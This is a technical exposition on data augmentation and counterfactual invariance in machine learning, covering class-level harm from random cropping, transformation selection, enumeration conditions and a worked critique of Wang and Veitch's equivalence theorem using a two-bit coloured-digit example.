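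A model that ignores all rotations must give the same output for a 6 and for the 9 it becomes when turned upside down. Suppose the ten digits are equally common and each shape appears as a 6 as often as it appears, upside down, as a 9. Then 6s and 9s make up 20% of the images, and the model gets at least half of them wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. On a test containing only 6s and 9s, it cannot exceed 50%.

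*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on the error of a classifier that is invariant to a group of transformations. The inputs that these transformations turn into one another form an orbit, and the classifier must give them all the same label. Its best choice is the most probable label in the orbit, and it misclassifies every input with a different label. If an orbit contains a 6 with probability 0.4 and a 9 with probability 0.3, the error is at least 0.3. A sufficiently flexible model can reach this bound. In an example from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), three quarters of the data lie in orbits split evenly between two labels, so an invariant classifier's accuracy is at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

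Wang, Zhu and colleagues also distinguish three effects of rotating a digit by 180 degrees. A 0 remains a 0, a 6 becomes a 9, and a 4 becomes a shape that does not occur in the data. The bound counts only errors from cases like the 6, but they prove that invariance can also be harmful in cases like the 4.

Handwritten 6s and 9s can often be told apart even after rotation. Ilse and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits rotated by random angles from 0 to 359 degrees, and it classified 95.9% of test digits correctly. All angles were equally common in training, so a digit's angle gave no clue to its label. Guessing between 6s and 9s would have limited accuracy to about 90%, so the network must have found other differences between them, presumably because many people write a 9 with a straighter tail.

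### Harm to particular classes

Random cropping has caused similar damage with photographs. It cuts a random rectangle out of the picture and enlarges it, and in the standard setting the rectangle can be as small as 8% of the picture. Researchers have studied the effect mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) reported that random cropping lowered accuracy on 12.3% of the classes, including a drop of 22 percentage points for cassette players.

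Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained 20 networks at each of several cropping strengths. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. When they reused the networks' features to identify species in another collection, cropping during the original training also lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

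They then gave already trained networks smaller and smaller crops to classify. For some classes 8% of the picture was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall when about half remained. So the same crop can preserve the label of one picture and destroy that of another. Destroyed labels cannot explain all the differences between classes, however, because weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small and does not alter any picture, also reduced accuracy on some classes.

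Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that faulty labels accounted for much of the apparent harm. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and many pictures show several objects but have only one label. With revised labels that accept every correct answer, the average accuracy loss on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. Accuracy on barn spiders, one of Balestriero and colleagues' main examples, was actually highest with the strongest cropping.

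The remaining harm often came from crops that made one class look like another. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to classify wheels as cars. Kirichenko and colleagues examined confusions in the worst-affected classes. About 53% were between similar objects, such as frying pans and woks, 21% between objects that often appear together, 16% between nearly identical classes, and 10% between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows.

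This explains why accuracy kept falling on the affected classes even after Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from them. If cropped cars reduce accuracy on wheels, the program should crop cars less. Kirichenko and colleagues adjusted the cropping of the 50 classes that networks had begun to predict wrongly most often. Average accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, compared with 43.0% under Balestriero and colleagues' remedy, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

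None of these experiments depended on a consistency penalty. A network trained only on augmented data can still learn to label most wheels correctly if whole wheels outnumber cropped cars. Hard consistency would not allow this compromise, because a car and a wheel must have the same representation if a crop of the car is identical to a photograph of the wheel.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) reported that average accuracy declined even more sharply on three datasets of small images, possibly because cropping a small image leaves few pixels. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (2025) analyses what happens when crops from different classes overlap during training without labels. *SynCo* cites experiments on two datasets in which performance improved with stronger augmentation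 until the augmentation began to remove relevant information. As a remedy, *IPF-RDA* (2025) proposes estimating which pixels best distinguish the classes and protecting them during augmentation.

### Selecting transformations by experiment

Choosing transformations by hand requires knowing how Z affects an image. For data from several domains, Ilse and colleagues proposed a procedure that relies less on this knowledge. It starts with ten candidates: changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue; rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing; and two kinds of flip. For each candidate, the procedure trains a classifier to predict the domain from the transformed images. It then selects the candidate whose classifier has the lowest accuracy on held-out images, averaged over five runs, and any others within that candidate's standard error. If the domain has become hard to predict, the transformation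 has presumably scrambled the features that the domain causes.

They then trained models with the selected transformations, without a consistency penalty, and tested them on domains absent from training:

| Data | Selected | Accuracy without augmentation | With the selected transformations | With all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at four angles | Rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | Hue, shifting | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
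| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

In the coloured digits, colour usually agreed with the label in the training set and usually disagreed with it in the test set. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that used only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. In PACS, accuracy rose most on sketches, from 54.1% to 72.2%. Using all ten transformations was much worse than using the selected ones, and on two of the three datasets it was worse than using none.

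The selection was clear-cut only for the rotated digits, where the classifier identified the domain of 65% of images when trained with rotation and at least 89% with any other candidate. For PACS, it was right about 96% or 97% of the time with every transformation, and the last candidate selected and the first rejected differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. For the coloured digits, every candidate gave an accuracy within half a percentage point of the 50% expected from guessing. The two training domains differed only in how often colour matched the label, so even the best possible classifier would have been right only 52.5% of the time. The selected transformations worked well on both PACS and the coloured digits, but such small differences are weak evidence that the procedure can reliably identify good transformations.

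The procedure can also favour transformations that destroy label information. Suppose that two clinics use identical cameras and lamps and contribute equally many photographs, but 40% of patients have retinopathy in one and 10% in the other. Guessing that every photograph with lesions came from the first clinic, and the rest from the second, is correct 65% of the time. A transformation that erased all lesions would reduce this accuracy to 50%, so the procedure would select it over one that left the photographs intact.

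Ilse and colleagues limited the strength of their candidate transformations so that none would completely destroy an image. They acknowledge that a selected transformation may alter features that the label causes, but argue that using it can still be worthwhile. In a simulation with five domain features and five label features, adding random noise to at least three domain features gave a lower error than no augmentation, even when the noise also affected some label features. This result applies to training with augmentation alone, whereas hard consistency would prevent the model from using any feature the noise disturbed.

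The domain classifier can mislead in the other direction too. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) applied a similar test to chest X-rays and found that augmentation could help a network identify which dataset an image came from. Augmentation may have strengthened the traces of the source, or it may have reduced memorisation, which would help the network learn any task, including this one.

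One could detect a transformation that erases lesions by training a second classifier to predict the label from the transformed images and scoring it separately for each class. This test would not detect the loss of a redundant clue, such as the elephant's grey skin, because the classifier could still predict the label from other features.

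## When the transformations reach every relevant outcome

A transformation that erases lesions makes the consistency constraint too strong. The constraint can also be too weak if the allowed transformations produce only some of the photographs that a change of lighting could have produced. The second premise of Wang and Veitch's theorem excludes this case by requiring the transformations to enumerate all potential outcomes of Z. They don't separately define "enumerate", which can mean several things.

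### A lamp with three settings

Suppose the lamp has three settings: off, dim and full. Each eye then has three potential photographs, of which the nurse takes one.

At a minimum, some transformation must turn the observed photograph X into X(z) for each z. In a clinic that always uses full light, two transformations are enough, one for the dim version and one for the version with the lamp off. Hard consistency gives each copy the same representation as the original, and therefore as every other copy, so the representation is counterfactually invariant.

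Wang and Veitch's proof uses a stronger condition: for any two values z and z', some transformation t satisfies t(X(z)) = X(z'). The two darkening programs do not meet this condition because neither can brighten a dim photograph.

One could also allow chains of transformations. Each program then changes the lamp by one setting, and applying the programs repeatedly reaches the other settings. The reachable set of an input is everything one can obtain from it in any number of steps. This set is an orbit if the transformations form a group, as rotations do, so that another transformation can undo each step and a single transformation can replace any two steps in a row.

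| Allowed programs | From full light to every setting in one step? | From any setting to any other in one step? | From any setting to any other in several steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darken to dim; darken to off | Yes | No | No |
| Darken by one setting; brighten by one setting | No | No | Yes |
| Set to off; set to dim; set to full | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Label preservation keeps the reachable set within the three photographs of the same eye. Enumeration requires it to contain all three.

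Chains become important when Z combines several factors. With five levels of lighting, four degrees of camera wear, and eye drops either used or not, each eye has 40 possible photographs. Programs that change one factor at a time can turn any photograph into only eight others in one step, but into all 39 others within three steps. Wang and Veitch consider it impossible in general to list every label-preserving transformation, because nobody knows all the spurious factors. They add that an incomplete set still enforces part of the constraint.

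### Causal essential sets

Wang and colleagues define a condition based on repeated application. It concerns their causal invariant transformations, which leave the causal feature g(X) unchanged. A set of such transformations is a causal essential set if, for all inputs x₁ and x₂ with g(x₁) = g(x₂), it contains finitely many transformations T₁, …, T_K with

(T₁ ∘ … ∘ T_K)(x₁) = x₂

where ∘ means applying one transformation after another.

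Their Theorem 3 concerns models h that satisfy h(x) = h(T(x)) for every T in a causal essential set. Among these models, those with the lowest expected loss in a single training domain are exactly the best predictors based on g(X) alone. Finding such a predictor therefore does not require knowing g or listing every transformation that preserves it.

This condition is stricter than enumeration because x₁ and x₂ may come from different patients. If g(X) is the pattern of lesions, a causal essential set must be able to turn one patient's blood vessels into another's whenever their lesions match, while enumeration only has to produce the same eye in other lighting. The result is also stronger, because the model ends up ignoring everything except the lesions.

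In another respect, the definition requires more than hard consistency needs. It requires a chain from x₁ to x₂ and another back, but an equality works in both directions. In a test with coloured digits, Wang and colleagues used a single transformation that replaces each digit with its white-on-black original. It is not a causal essential set, because it cannot turn a white 7 red. But hard consistency gives a red 7 and its green version the same representation as their shared white original, and therefore as each other. A program that converted every retina photograph to standard lighting would work the same way, provided the training data included comparable eyes in every lighting.

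### Is one degree enough?

Wang and colleagues give rotation by one degree as an example of a small causal essential set. If images with the same causal feature differ only by a rotation of a whole number of degrees, repeating the one-degree rotation turns any of them into any other.

Now suppose all the training digits are upright. Comparing each with its copy rotated by 1 degree makes the representations at 0 and 1 degrees equal. No training image lies at 1 degree, so nothing makes the representations at 1 and 2 degrees equal. A network could recognise the digit perfectly at 0 and 1 degrees, give arbitrary outputs at 2 degrees, and incur no penalty.

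The theorem is nevertheless correct, because its constraint applies to every possible input. The proof in the supplementary material supposes that h differs between two inputs with the same causal feature. A chain of transformations leads from one to the other, and h stays the same at each step, which is a contradiction. Each step relies on the equality h(x) = h(T(x)) at an intermediate image. The training objective guarantees less than this. It requires

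E[sup D(h(X), h(T(X)))] = 0

where D measures the discrepancy between two outputs, sup takes the largest discrepancy over the set of transformations, and E averages over the training distribution. This gives equality only with probability one under that distribution, and the intermediate images may have probability zero.

An assumption about the support of the data, meaning the range of inputs that can occur in training, closes the gap. The distribution of T(X) must be absolutely continuous with respect to that of X, which means that any set of images with probability zero under the training distribution must also have probability zero after the transformation. The equality then also holds at T(X) and, by the same argument, after any number of steps. Digits scanned at all 360 whole-degree angles satisfy this assumption. Digits scanned at angles from −30 to 30 degrees do not, so the constraint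 covers angles up to 31 degrees but does not reach 32.

One can also change the training procedure. If a program rotates each training digit by a random number of degrees before comparing it with a copy rotated one degree further, the constraint covers the whole circle, as it would with all 360 rotations. Wang and colleagues' algorithm instead compares each training image with copies one step away.

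If the angle can vary continuously, even a constraint on every input leaves some angles unconnected, because one-degree rotations never take a page from 0 to half a degree. Each rotation also recomputes the image on the pixel grid and usually blurs it slightly, so ninety one-degree rotations do not give quite the same image as a page scanned at 90 degrees.

Wang and colleagues' worked example has the same weakness. The input is a triangle with one corner at the origin, and the causal feature is its area. Their causal essential set contains rotations by up to 45 degrees, operations that lengthen one side by a factor of up to 1.5 and shorten another to match, a shear and two reflections. In a simulation, they fixed the rotation at 15 degrees and the factor at 1.1. The length of one side can then change only by powers of 1.1, so the transformations leave most triangles of equal area unconnected.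 The support assumption still holds, because the corners are normally distributed and can lie anywhere.

A simple model may be unable to exploit such gaps. For example, any quadratic function of a point's two coordinates that is unchanged by a 15-degree rotation is unchanged by every rotation. A large neural network can be unchanged by a 15-degree rotation and still change under some other rotations.

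### Photographs that cannot be brightened

Enumeration also depends on how much information each photograph contains. The two eyes from earlier, one with small haemorrhages and one without, look identical in a very dark photograph. A function gives one output for each input, so no function of the dark photograph can produce the bright photographs of both eyes. In general, t(X(z)) = X(z') is possible only if X(z) determines X(z'). Turning any potential photograph into any other therefore requires each photograph to determine all the others, a property called recoverability.

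Hard consistency doesn't require the brightening program if the clinic has also photographed comparable eyes in good light. Darkening turns both bright photographs into the same dark one, so the model must treat them alike and can no longer detect the haemorrhages. The same would happen under counterfactual invariance if the room could be that dark.

A random generator can also produce the missing outcomes. Given the dark photograph, it could sometimes produce a bright eye with haemorrhages and sometimes one without. Some of these images would be wrong for the patient. Under hard consistency this does no further harm, because the two bright photographs must already have the same representation. In augmentation-only training it matters, because some healthy-looking eyes would be labelled "diseased".

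A unit-specific method uses information from outside the photograph. A nurse who photographs each eye twice, with the lamp on and off, gets the correct counterpart for every patient. A generator given only the dark photograph cannot do this, however realistic its images are.

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, assume that an image is an invertible function of factors such as shape and colour. One can therefore recover the factors from the image, change one of them and compute the new image.

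### What the model can still use

When enumeration fails, the representation may still respond to values of Z that the transformations do not reach. Suppose photographs have an average brightness of 100 with the lamp on and 40 with it off, and a program changes brightness by up to 10%. The copies range from 90 to 110 and from 36 to 44. A representation that ignores differences within each range but records which range a photograph belongs to incurs no penalty. In the first clinic, where retinopathy is more common among patients photographed with the lamp on, this information improves predictions, so training favours keeping it. Ten successive increases of 10% would raise brightness from 40 to above 100, but they would pass through levels that never occur in the training data.

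Wang and Veitch cite two experiments as evidence that networks can memorise the transformations used in training and fail on new ones. In the older of the two, the evidence is mixed. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, took a network trained on sharp photographs from ImageNet and trained it further on various blurred ones. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's five best guesses:

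| Test images | No further training | Sharp and defocused | Defocused only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.0% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Strongly defocused | 61.0% | 87.9% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 79.6% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

Training on camera shake, simulated with random camera paths, improved accuracy on every kind of blur. Adding defocused images to the sharp ones improved accuracy on camera shake but slightly reduced it on horizontal motion. Training on defocused images alone severely reduced accuracy on sharp ones. A network's accuracy on a new blur thus depended on which blurs it was trained on, and more varied training improved it.

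Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found a much sharper failure. They trained networks from scratch to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, and compared them with people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The networks outperformed people on the exact distortion used in training. But a network trained with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on images with uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount but looks much the same to people.

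Neither experiment used a consistency penalty. A penalty on pairs with salt-and-pepper noise would not directly constrain how a network treats images with uniform noise, so coverage would remain a problem. The figures come from convolutional networks of 2018 or earlier, so they do not measure how well current models perform on new distortions. Researchers still use the test, though. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares human errors with those of networks trained on one kind of distortion and tested on all the others.

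### Edits by people

People can make changes that are hard to program, such as rewriting part of a text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had annotators do this with as few changes as possible. As Wang and colleagues point out, these edits change the causal feature and keep everything else. An annotator might turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one without changing the plot summary. The two versions have different labels, so a consistency penalty on the pair would be a mistake. Such pairs are useful because the same plot summary now occurs with both labels and no longer helps to predict them. Enumeration requires the opposite kind of edit, which keeps the verdict and changes the incidental features of the text.

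Joshi and He later studied why such data sometimes don't help. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, cite them for the point that the edits may be too uniform to make a model robust. If annotators mostly replaced "great" with "terrible", a model could learn these words and neglect other ways of expressing an opinion.

Mouli and colleagues point out another problem, which is that a person or program constructing a counterfactual must decide what the current value of Z is, and may assume the most likely one. Their Theorem 1 shows that a representation trained on the resulting pairs is not, in general, counterfactually invariant. The pairs can impose a weaker constraint than counterfactual invariance requires, but never a stronger one.

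The proof uses X = Z + 2U, where Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An input of 1 can arise from Z = 1 and U = 0, or from Z = −1 and U = 1. The second combination is twice as likely, so the editor uses it, changes Z to 1, and pairs 1 with 3. It pairs −1 with −3 in the same way. But when U = 0, changing Z turns 1 into −1, so an invariant function must give all four inputs the same output. A model that gives the same output within each of the editor's pairs can still use the sign of X.

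In this example the mistake may even be desirable. The sign of X changes with Z only when U = 0, so it is stable for 80% of units, whereas exact invariance would allow only constant functions. The harm from the mistake depends on how common the neglected cases are where the model is used.

They also give an example with product reviews, in which 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Straightforward reviewers write positively about products they like and negatively about ones they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers write neutrally about products they like and positively about ones they dislike. An editor who takes every positive review at face value writes only a negative counterpart for it, so a model may still treat neutral reviews differently. But the example works only if the training data contain no neutral reviews. A neutral review must come from a sarcastic reviewer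 who likes the product, so the editor would correctly pair it with a positive one, supplying the missing connection between neutral and positive reviews.

Mouli and colleagues' remedy is to suggest values of Z to the annotator, either by considering every likely value or by drawing one at random according to its probability given the text.

### Generated images

Image generators can make changes that neither simple programs nor annotators can easily make, but they have to learn how from data. This is difficult when the factors are associated. If nearly every 7 in the training data is red, the data provide little evidence about which features of a 7 belong to its shape and which to its colour.

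Reddy and colleagues measure such associations by mutual information, which is zero when two factors are independent, and show that assigning either factor at random removes the association between them. They assign the digit rather than the colours, so only one factor has to change. The new image may then have a different label, so it is suitable for augmentation-only training but not for a consistency penalty. In one of their tests, each digit had its own combination of digit colour and background colour in 95% of the training images, while any combination could occur in the test images. Ordinary training reached 50.1% accuracy. Adding digits from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, raised accuracy to 73.8%. When a conditional GAN, another kind of generator, was used for the same intervention, accuracy fell to 41.0%.

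They trained these generators only on images that lacked the usual association. The method therefore needs some such images and a generator good enough to learn from them.

In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) investigated generated chest X-rays as training data. Their classifier had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the spurious factor was the patient's sex. They drew biased training sets from 187,000 X-rays. At a bias of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had the condition. They added one generated image for each real one, reversing the proportions in the generated set so that sex no longer predicted disease overall. They then tested the classifier on X-rays without this bias.

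They compared three rules for what else should change when the generator changes one variable. The deterministic rule keeps all other variables fixed. The undirected rule adjusts them by their statistical association with the changed variable. The causal rule adjusts only the variables that the changed variable affects, according to a graph in which age causes fluid and both affect lung volume. With each rule, they produced either counterfactual versions of real X-rays or new images.

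They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. Averaged over 21 combinations of bias and amount of labelled data, AUC was 78.9% without generated images and between 79.8% and 82.3% with them. New images did slightly better on average than counterfactuals under every rule. With few labelled images, the counterfactuals were less varied, presumably because each was a modification of an existing X-ray. The gains do not show that the generator produced correct pairs, because new images also raised AUC and they are not counterparts of any particular patient's X-ray.

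Generated images barely helped when sex and disease coincided completely. With all images labelled and a bias of 0.95, they raised AUC from 81.8% to between 82.2% and 84.3%. With a bias of 1, AUC stayed close to 50%. The training data at that bias contained no men with the condition and no healthy women, so the generator had no examples of the combinations it was supposed to produce.

The generator also changed things it should have left alone. When Ibrahim and colleagues changed only the lung volume, the apparent diagnosis flipped in about 31% of images under the causal rule, 32% under the deterministic rule and 56% under the undirected rule. Adding or removing fluid also shifted the apparent age by nearly ten years under the undirected rule and by less than four under the others. These figures include the errors of the programs that read age and diagnosis from the images, but flips on this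 scale would make the pairs unsafe for hard consistency. The causal rule also depends on having the right graph. In an experiment with coloured digits, reversing the graph's arrows made the rule perform as badly as the worse of the other two in each comparison.

In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim and colleagues use generated X-rays to test a classifier instead of training one. They generate sixteen versions of each image, combining two sexes with eight ages from 20 to 90, so the set covers a fixed grid of values. To check whether this reveals bias, they added 1 to a classifier's log-odds of disease for all women. The classifier's loss on real images barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.443, but its average loss over the generated versions rose from 0.594 to 0.771. Such a test can therefore reveal a dependence on Z that does not show up in ordinary test data, but only for the values on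 the grid, and only if the generator changes nothing else that matters to the diagnosis.

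## The equivalence theorem, step by step

Wang and Veitch's Theorem 9 combines the two premises. Suppose that a set of transformations preserves the label, so that each one acts like a change in Z alone, and that it enumerates all potential outcomes of Z. According to the theorem, either of two kinds of training then yields the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the original data:

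- training on the original data under hard consistency;
- augmentation-only training, provided that Z is purely spurious.

Both claims concern an ideal case with unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and training that finds the true minimum. In that case, the first claim holds and can be proved in a few lines. The second needs a further condition, which the published proof introduces as a notational convenience.

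### An example with two bits

Wang and Veitch illustrate their paper with a problem from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), which reduces the coloured digits to two bits. X₁ stands for the shape of the digit (0–4 or 5–9) and X₂ for its colour (red or green). Both bits and the label Y take the values +1 and −1.

In the version used here, Y is a fair coin. X₁ agrees with Y 75% of the time. X₂ agrees with Y 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time at test. The errors in the two bits are independent.

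Let Z be the colour of the ink, which X₂ records exactly. Each input then has two potential outcomes, (X₁, +1) and (X₁, −1), and its invariant part is X₁. The transformation flips X₂ and leaves X₁ unchanged. It turns X(z) into X(−z), as a change of ink would, so it preserves the label. Together, the transformation and the identity map reach both potential outcomes from either one.

The example also fits Wang and Veitch's account of domains, in which only the distribution of a hidden common cause U may change. Suppose U consists of two independent coins, A and B, where A is fair and B lands on +1 in 90% of training cases and 10% of test cases. Setting Y = A and Z = A·B gives the required percentages.

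An ordinary classifier uses both bits to compute the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of +1 to the probability of −1. Because the bits err independently, their contributions to the log-odds add. Each bit contributes in the direction of its sign, X₁ by log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and X₂ by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. X₂'s contribution is larger, so the classifier predicts the value of X₂ even when the bits disagree, and its accuracy is 90% in training and 10% at test.

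Kamath and colleagues found the same failure with squared loss and two training domains, in which colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time. When the association reversed, the predictor that did best in training was wrong 90% of the time. Its average loss, measured as half the squared error, was 0.985, compared with 0.375 for a predictor that used only shape and 0.5 for one that always answered 0.

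### Why consistent and invariant representations coincide

A representation φ is consistent if φ(X) = φ(t(X)) almost surely for every allowed transformation t. The theorem's central claim is that the consistent representations are exactly the counterfactually invariant ones. Each direction of the proof uses one of the two premises.

Suppose first that φ is consistent, and take any two values z and z'. Consider the units whose actual value of Z was a, so that the observed input X is X(a). By enumeration, some transformation t₁ turns X into X(z), and another, t₂, turns X into X(z'). Therefore

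φ(X(z)) = φ(t₁(X)) = φ(X) = φ(t₂(X)) = φ(X(z'))

The outer equalities follow from enumeration and the inner ones from consistency. The same argument works for every actual value a. If Z has finitely many values, the combined exceptions for all of them still have probability zero, so φ is counterfactually invariant. This half does not use label preservation.

Now suppose that φ is counterfactually invariant, and take any allowed transformation t. Among the units with actual value a, label preservation says that t(X(a)) = X(z') for some z'. Therefore

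φ(t(X)) = φ(X(z')) = φ(X(a)) = φ(X)

Here the first equality comes from label preservation and the second from invariance. So φ is consistent, and enumeration was not needed.

In the published proof, Wang and Veitch assume for convenience that every observed input is X(z₀) for one fixed value z₀. They also use the stronger form of enumeration, which applies the consistency constraint at X(z) even if that input never occurs in training. Neither is necessary if the proof goes through the observed input.

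Neither half of the proof uses the label, the common cause or the direction of causation, so the result holds for all three causal structures that Wang and Veitch allow. This is why they call ideal augmentation the "gold standard".

In the two-bit example, consistency means that φ(x₁, +1) = φ(x₁, −1), so φ can depend only on X₁. Other sets of transformations show what happens without one premise or both:

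| Allowed changes | Consistent representations | Best training accuracy | Accuracy of that model at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any function of X₁ and X₂ | 90% | 10% |
| Flip X₂ | Functions of X₁ | 75% | 75% |
| Flip X₂; flip X₁ | Constants | 50% | 50% |
| Flip both bits together | Functions of the product X₁·X₂ | 50% | 50% |

With no transformations, enumeration fails, and a consistent representation may use colour. Flipping X₁ as well breaks label preservation, because changing the ink does not change a digit's shape. Every consistent representation is still invariant, but X₁ is no longer consistent, so training loses the only useful feature it should have kept.

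Flipping both bits together violates both premises. The consistent representations can depend only on whether the two bits agree. Their agreement changes with the ink, so it is not invariant to Z, and it carries no information about the label because the bits agree equally often for both values of Y.

### Why training still needs the loss

Because constants also satisfy the constraint, Wang and Veitch look for the representation φ, and a predictor w on top of it, that minimise

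E[L(Y, w(φ(X)))], subject to φ being counterfactually invariant

where L is the loss. Hard consistency has the same objective with a different constraint. Since the two constraints allow the same representations, the two problems have the same solutions.

In the example, the minimum is over functions of X₁. With cross-entropy loss, the best of these gives the true probability of the label given X₁, which is 75% for the value that X₁ indicates. Its log-odds are +1.10 or −1.10. The following table compares it with the ordinary classifier and with a constant, using natural logarithms for the loss:

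| Predictor | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both bits | 0.277 | 1.695 | 90% | 10% |
| Uses X₁ only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 75% | 75% |
| Always gives 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |

The constraint excludes the first predictor, and the second has a lower loss than the third. Training loss therefore increases from 0.277 to 0.562. Test accuracy stays at 75% because X₁ agrees with the label equally often in both domains, which neither the constraint nor the loss guarantees in general.

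In a version with four training domains and unequal numbers of the two labels, Wang and Veitch reached nearly the same solution by using differences between the domains instead of transformed copies. Their method gave log-odds between 1.03 and 1.16 in absolute value, always with the sign of X₁.

The theorem determines the predictor but not the representation. A network could represent X₁ by +1 and −1 or by +5 and −5 and still make the same predictions, because the weights in the final layer can offset the difference in scale.

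The result also does not depend on how often the program flips X₂. If it flips X₂ with probability p and otherwise leaves the input unchanged, the average consistency penalty is

p · E[d(φ(X), φ(t(X)))]

where t is the flip. For any p above zero, this is zero only if the two representations agree. One flipped copy in a thousand therefore imposes the same hard constraint as one in two. With a finite weight λ, the effective strength of the penalty is λp, and the flip rate does matter.

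Under hard consistency, the loss is also the same whether it is computed on originals or on copies, because a consistent model gives an original and its copy the same output, and both have the same label.

### Training on the copies alone

Augmentation-only training has no such constraint. Under cross-entropy, its best prediction for an input x is the distribution of Y among all augmented inputs equal to x. The second claim holds only if this distribution depends on just the invariant part of x.

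The published proof has three steps. The first treats the augmented data as a mixture of potential outcomes:

P̃(x, y) = Σ q(z) · P(X(z) = x, Y = y)

Here P̃ is the augmented distribution, the sum runs over the values of Z, and q(z) is the share of copies with value z. In the second step, each term describes the inputs and labels under the intervention do(Z = z), because Z does not cause Y.

The third step uses the assumption that Z is purely spurious. Under this assumption, once Z is known, the input gives no more information about the label than its invariant part does. Intervening on Z leaves the relationship between the invariant part and the label unchanged, since Z causes neither of them. The probability of the label given x is therefore the same in every term and depends only on the invariant part, so the best predictor is invariant.

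The difficulty is in the first step, which takes the share q(z) to be the same for both labels. This is correct if every original input has the same value z₀, as Wang and Veitch assume, and the program chooses t without using the label. But if Z never varies in the original data, it cannot have the association with Y that their definition of a spurious factor requires. If Z does vary, the same transformation takes different units to different values of Z, and part of the original association remains.

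The two-bit example makes this easy to check. If the program flips X₂ with probability p, the new X₂ agrees with Y in two cases. Either it agreed before and the program left it alone, or it disagreed before and the program flipped it. The probability of agreement is

0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.8p

The test inputs in the last column of the following table are not flipped:

| Flip rate p | Agreement of X₂ with Y in the augmented data | Log-odds from X₂ | What the best classifier predicts | Test accuracy |
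|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | The value of X₂ | 10% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.52 | The value of X₂ | 10% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 0.66 | The value of X₁ | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | The value of X₁ | 75% |
| 0.9 | 18% | −1.52 | The opposite of X₂ | 90% |

At p = 0.1, all the stated premises of the theorem hold. The flip preserves the label, the transformations enumerate both potential outcomes, and Z is purely spurious, because X₂, which equals Z, is the only part of the input that depends on the ink. The best classifier still relies on colour and fails at test time. The first step of the proof does not hold because X₂ = +1 in 82% of the augmented inputs with label +1 and 18% of those with label −1, so no single share q(+1) can describe both groups.

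The classifier begins to follow X₁ once X₂ agrees with the label less than 75% of the time, which happens when p exceeds 0.1875, but it is still not invariant. At p = 0.3, the log-odds for a digit with X₁ = +1 are 1.76 in one colour and 0.44 in the other. The predicted label is the same in both colours, so accuracy does not reveal the remaining dependence on colour. Only p = 0.5 removes this dependence. At p = 0.9, the classifier learns the opposite association and does well at test by luck, but its accuracy on unflipped training-domain inputs is 10%.

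The missing condition is that the value of Z in the augmented data must be independent of everything about the unit, not only its label. If the new colour X₂ were set to X₁·Y, it would be independent of Y on its own, but X₁ and X₂ together would determine Y, because X₁·X₂ = Y. When the new value is independent of the whole unit, the first step is valid and the rest of the proof follows.

A program meets this condition if it chooses a new colour without regard to the old one. The colours need not be equally common. If the program makes 90% of all digits red whatever their label, colour is still independent of the label. Keeping the originals in the training set would bring the dependence back. With one original for every copy recoloured by a fair coin flip, X₂ would agree with the label in 70% of the combined data and would still contribute 0.85 to the log-odds.

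Feder and colleagues meet the condition by using every potential outcome of each unit equally often. In their clinical example, each note appears once in each caregiver's style, with the original used for its actual author. The caregiver's identity is then uniformly distributed and independent of the diagnosis. With two bits, this means one original and one flipped copy of each digit, or p = 0.5.

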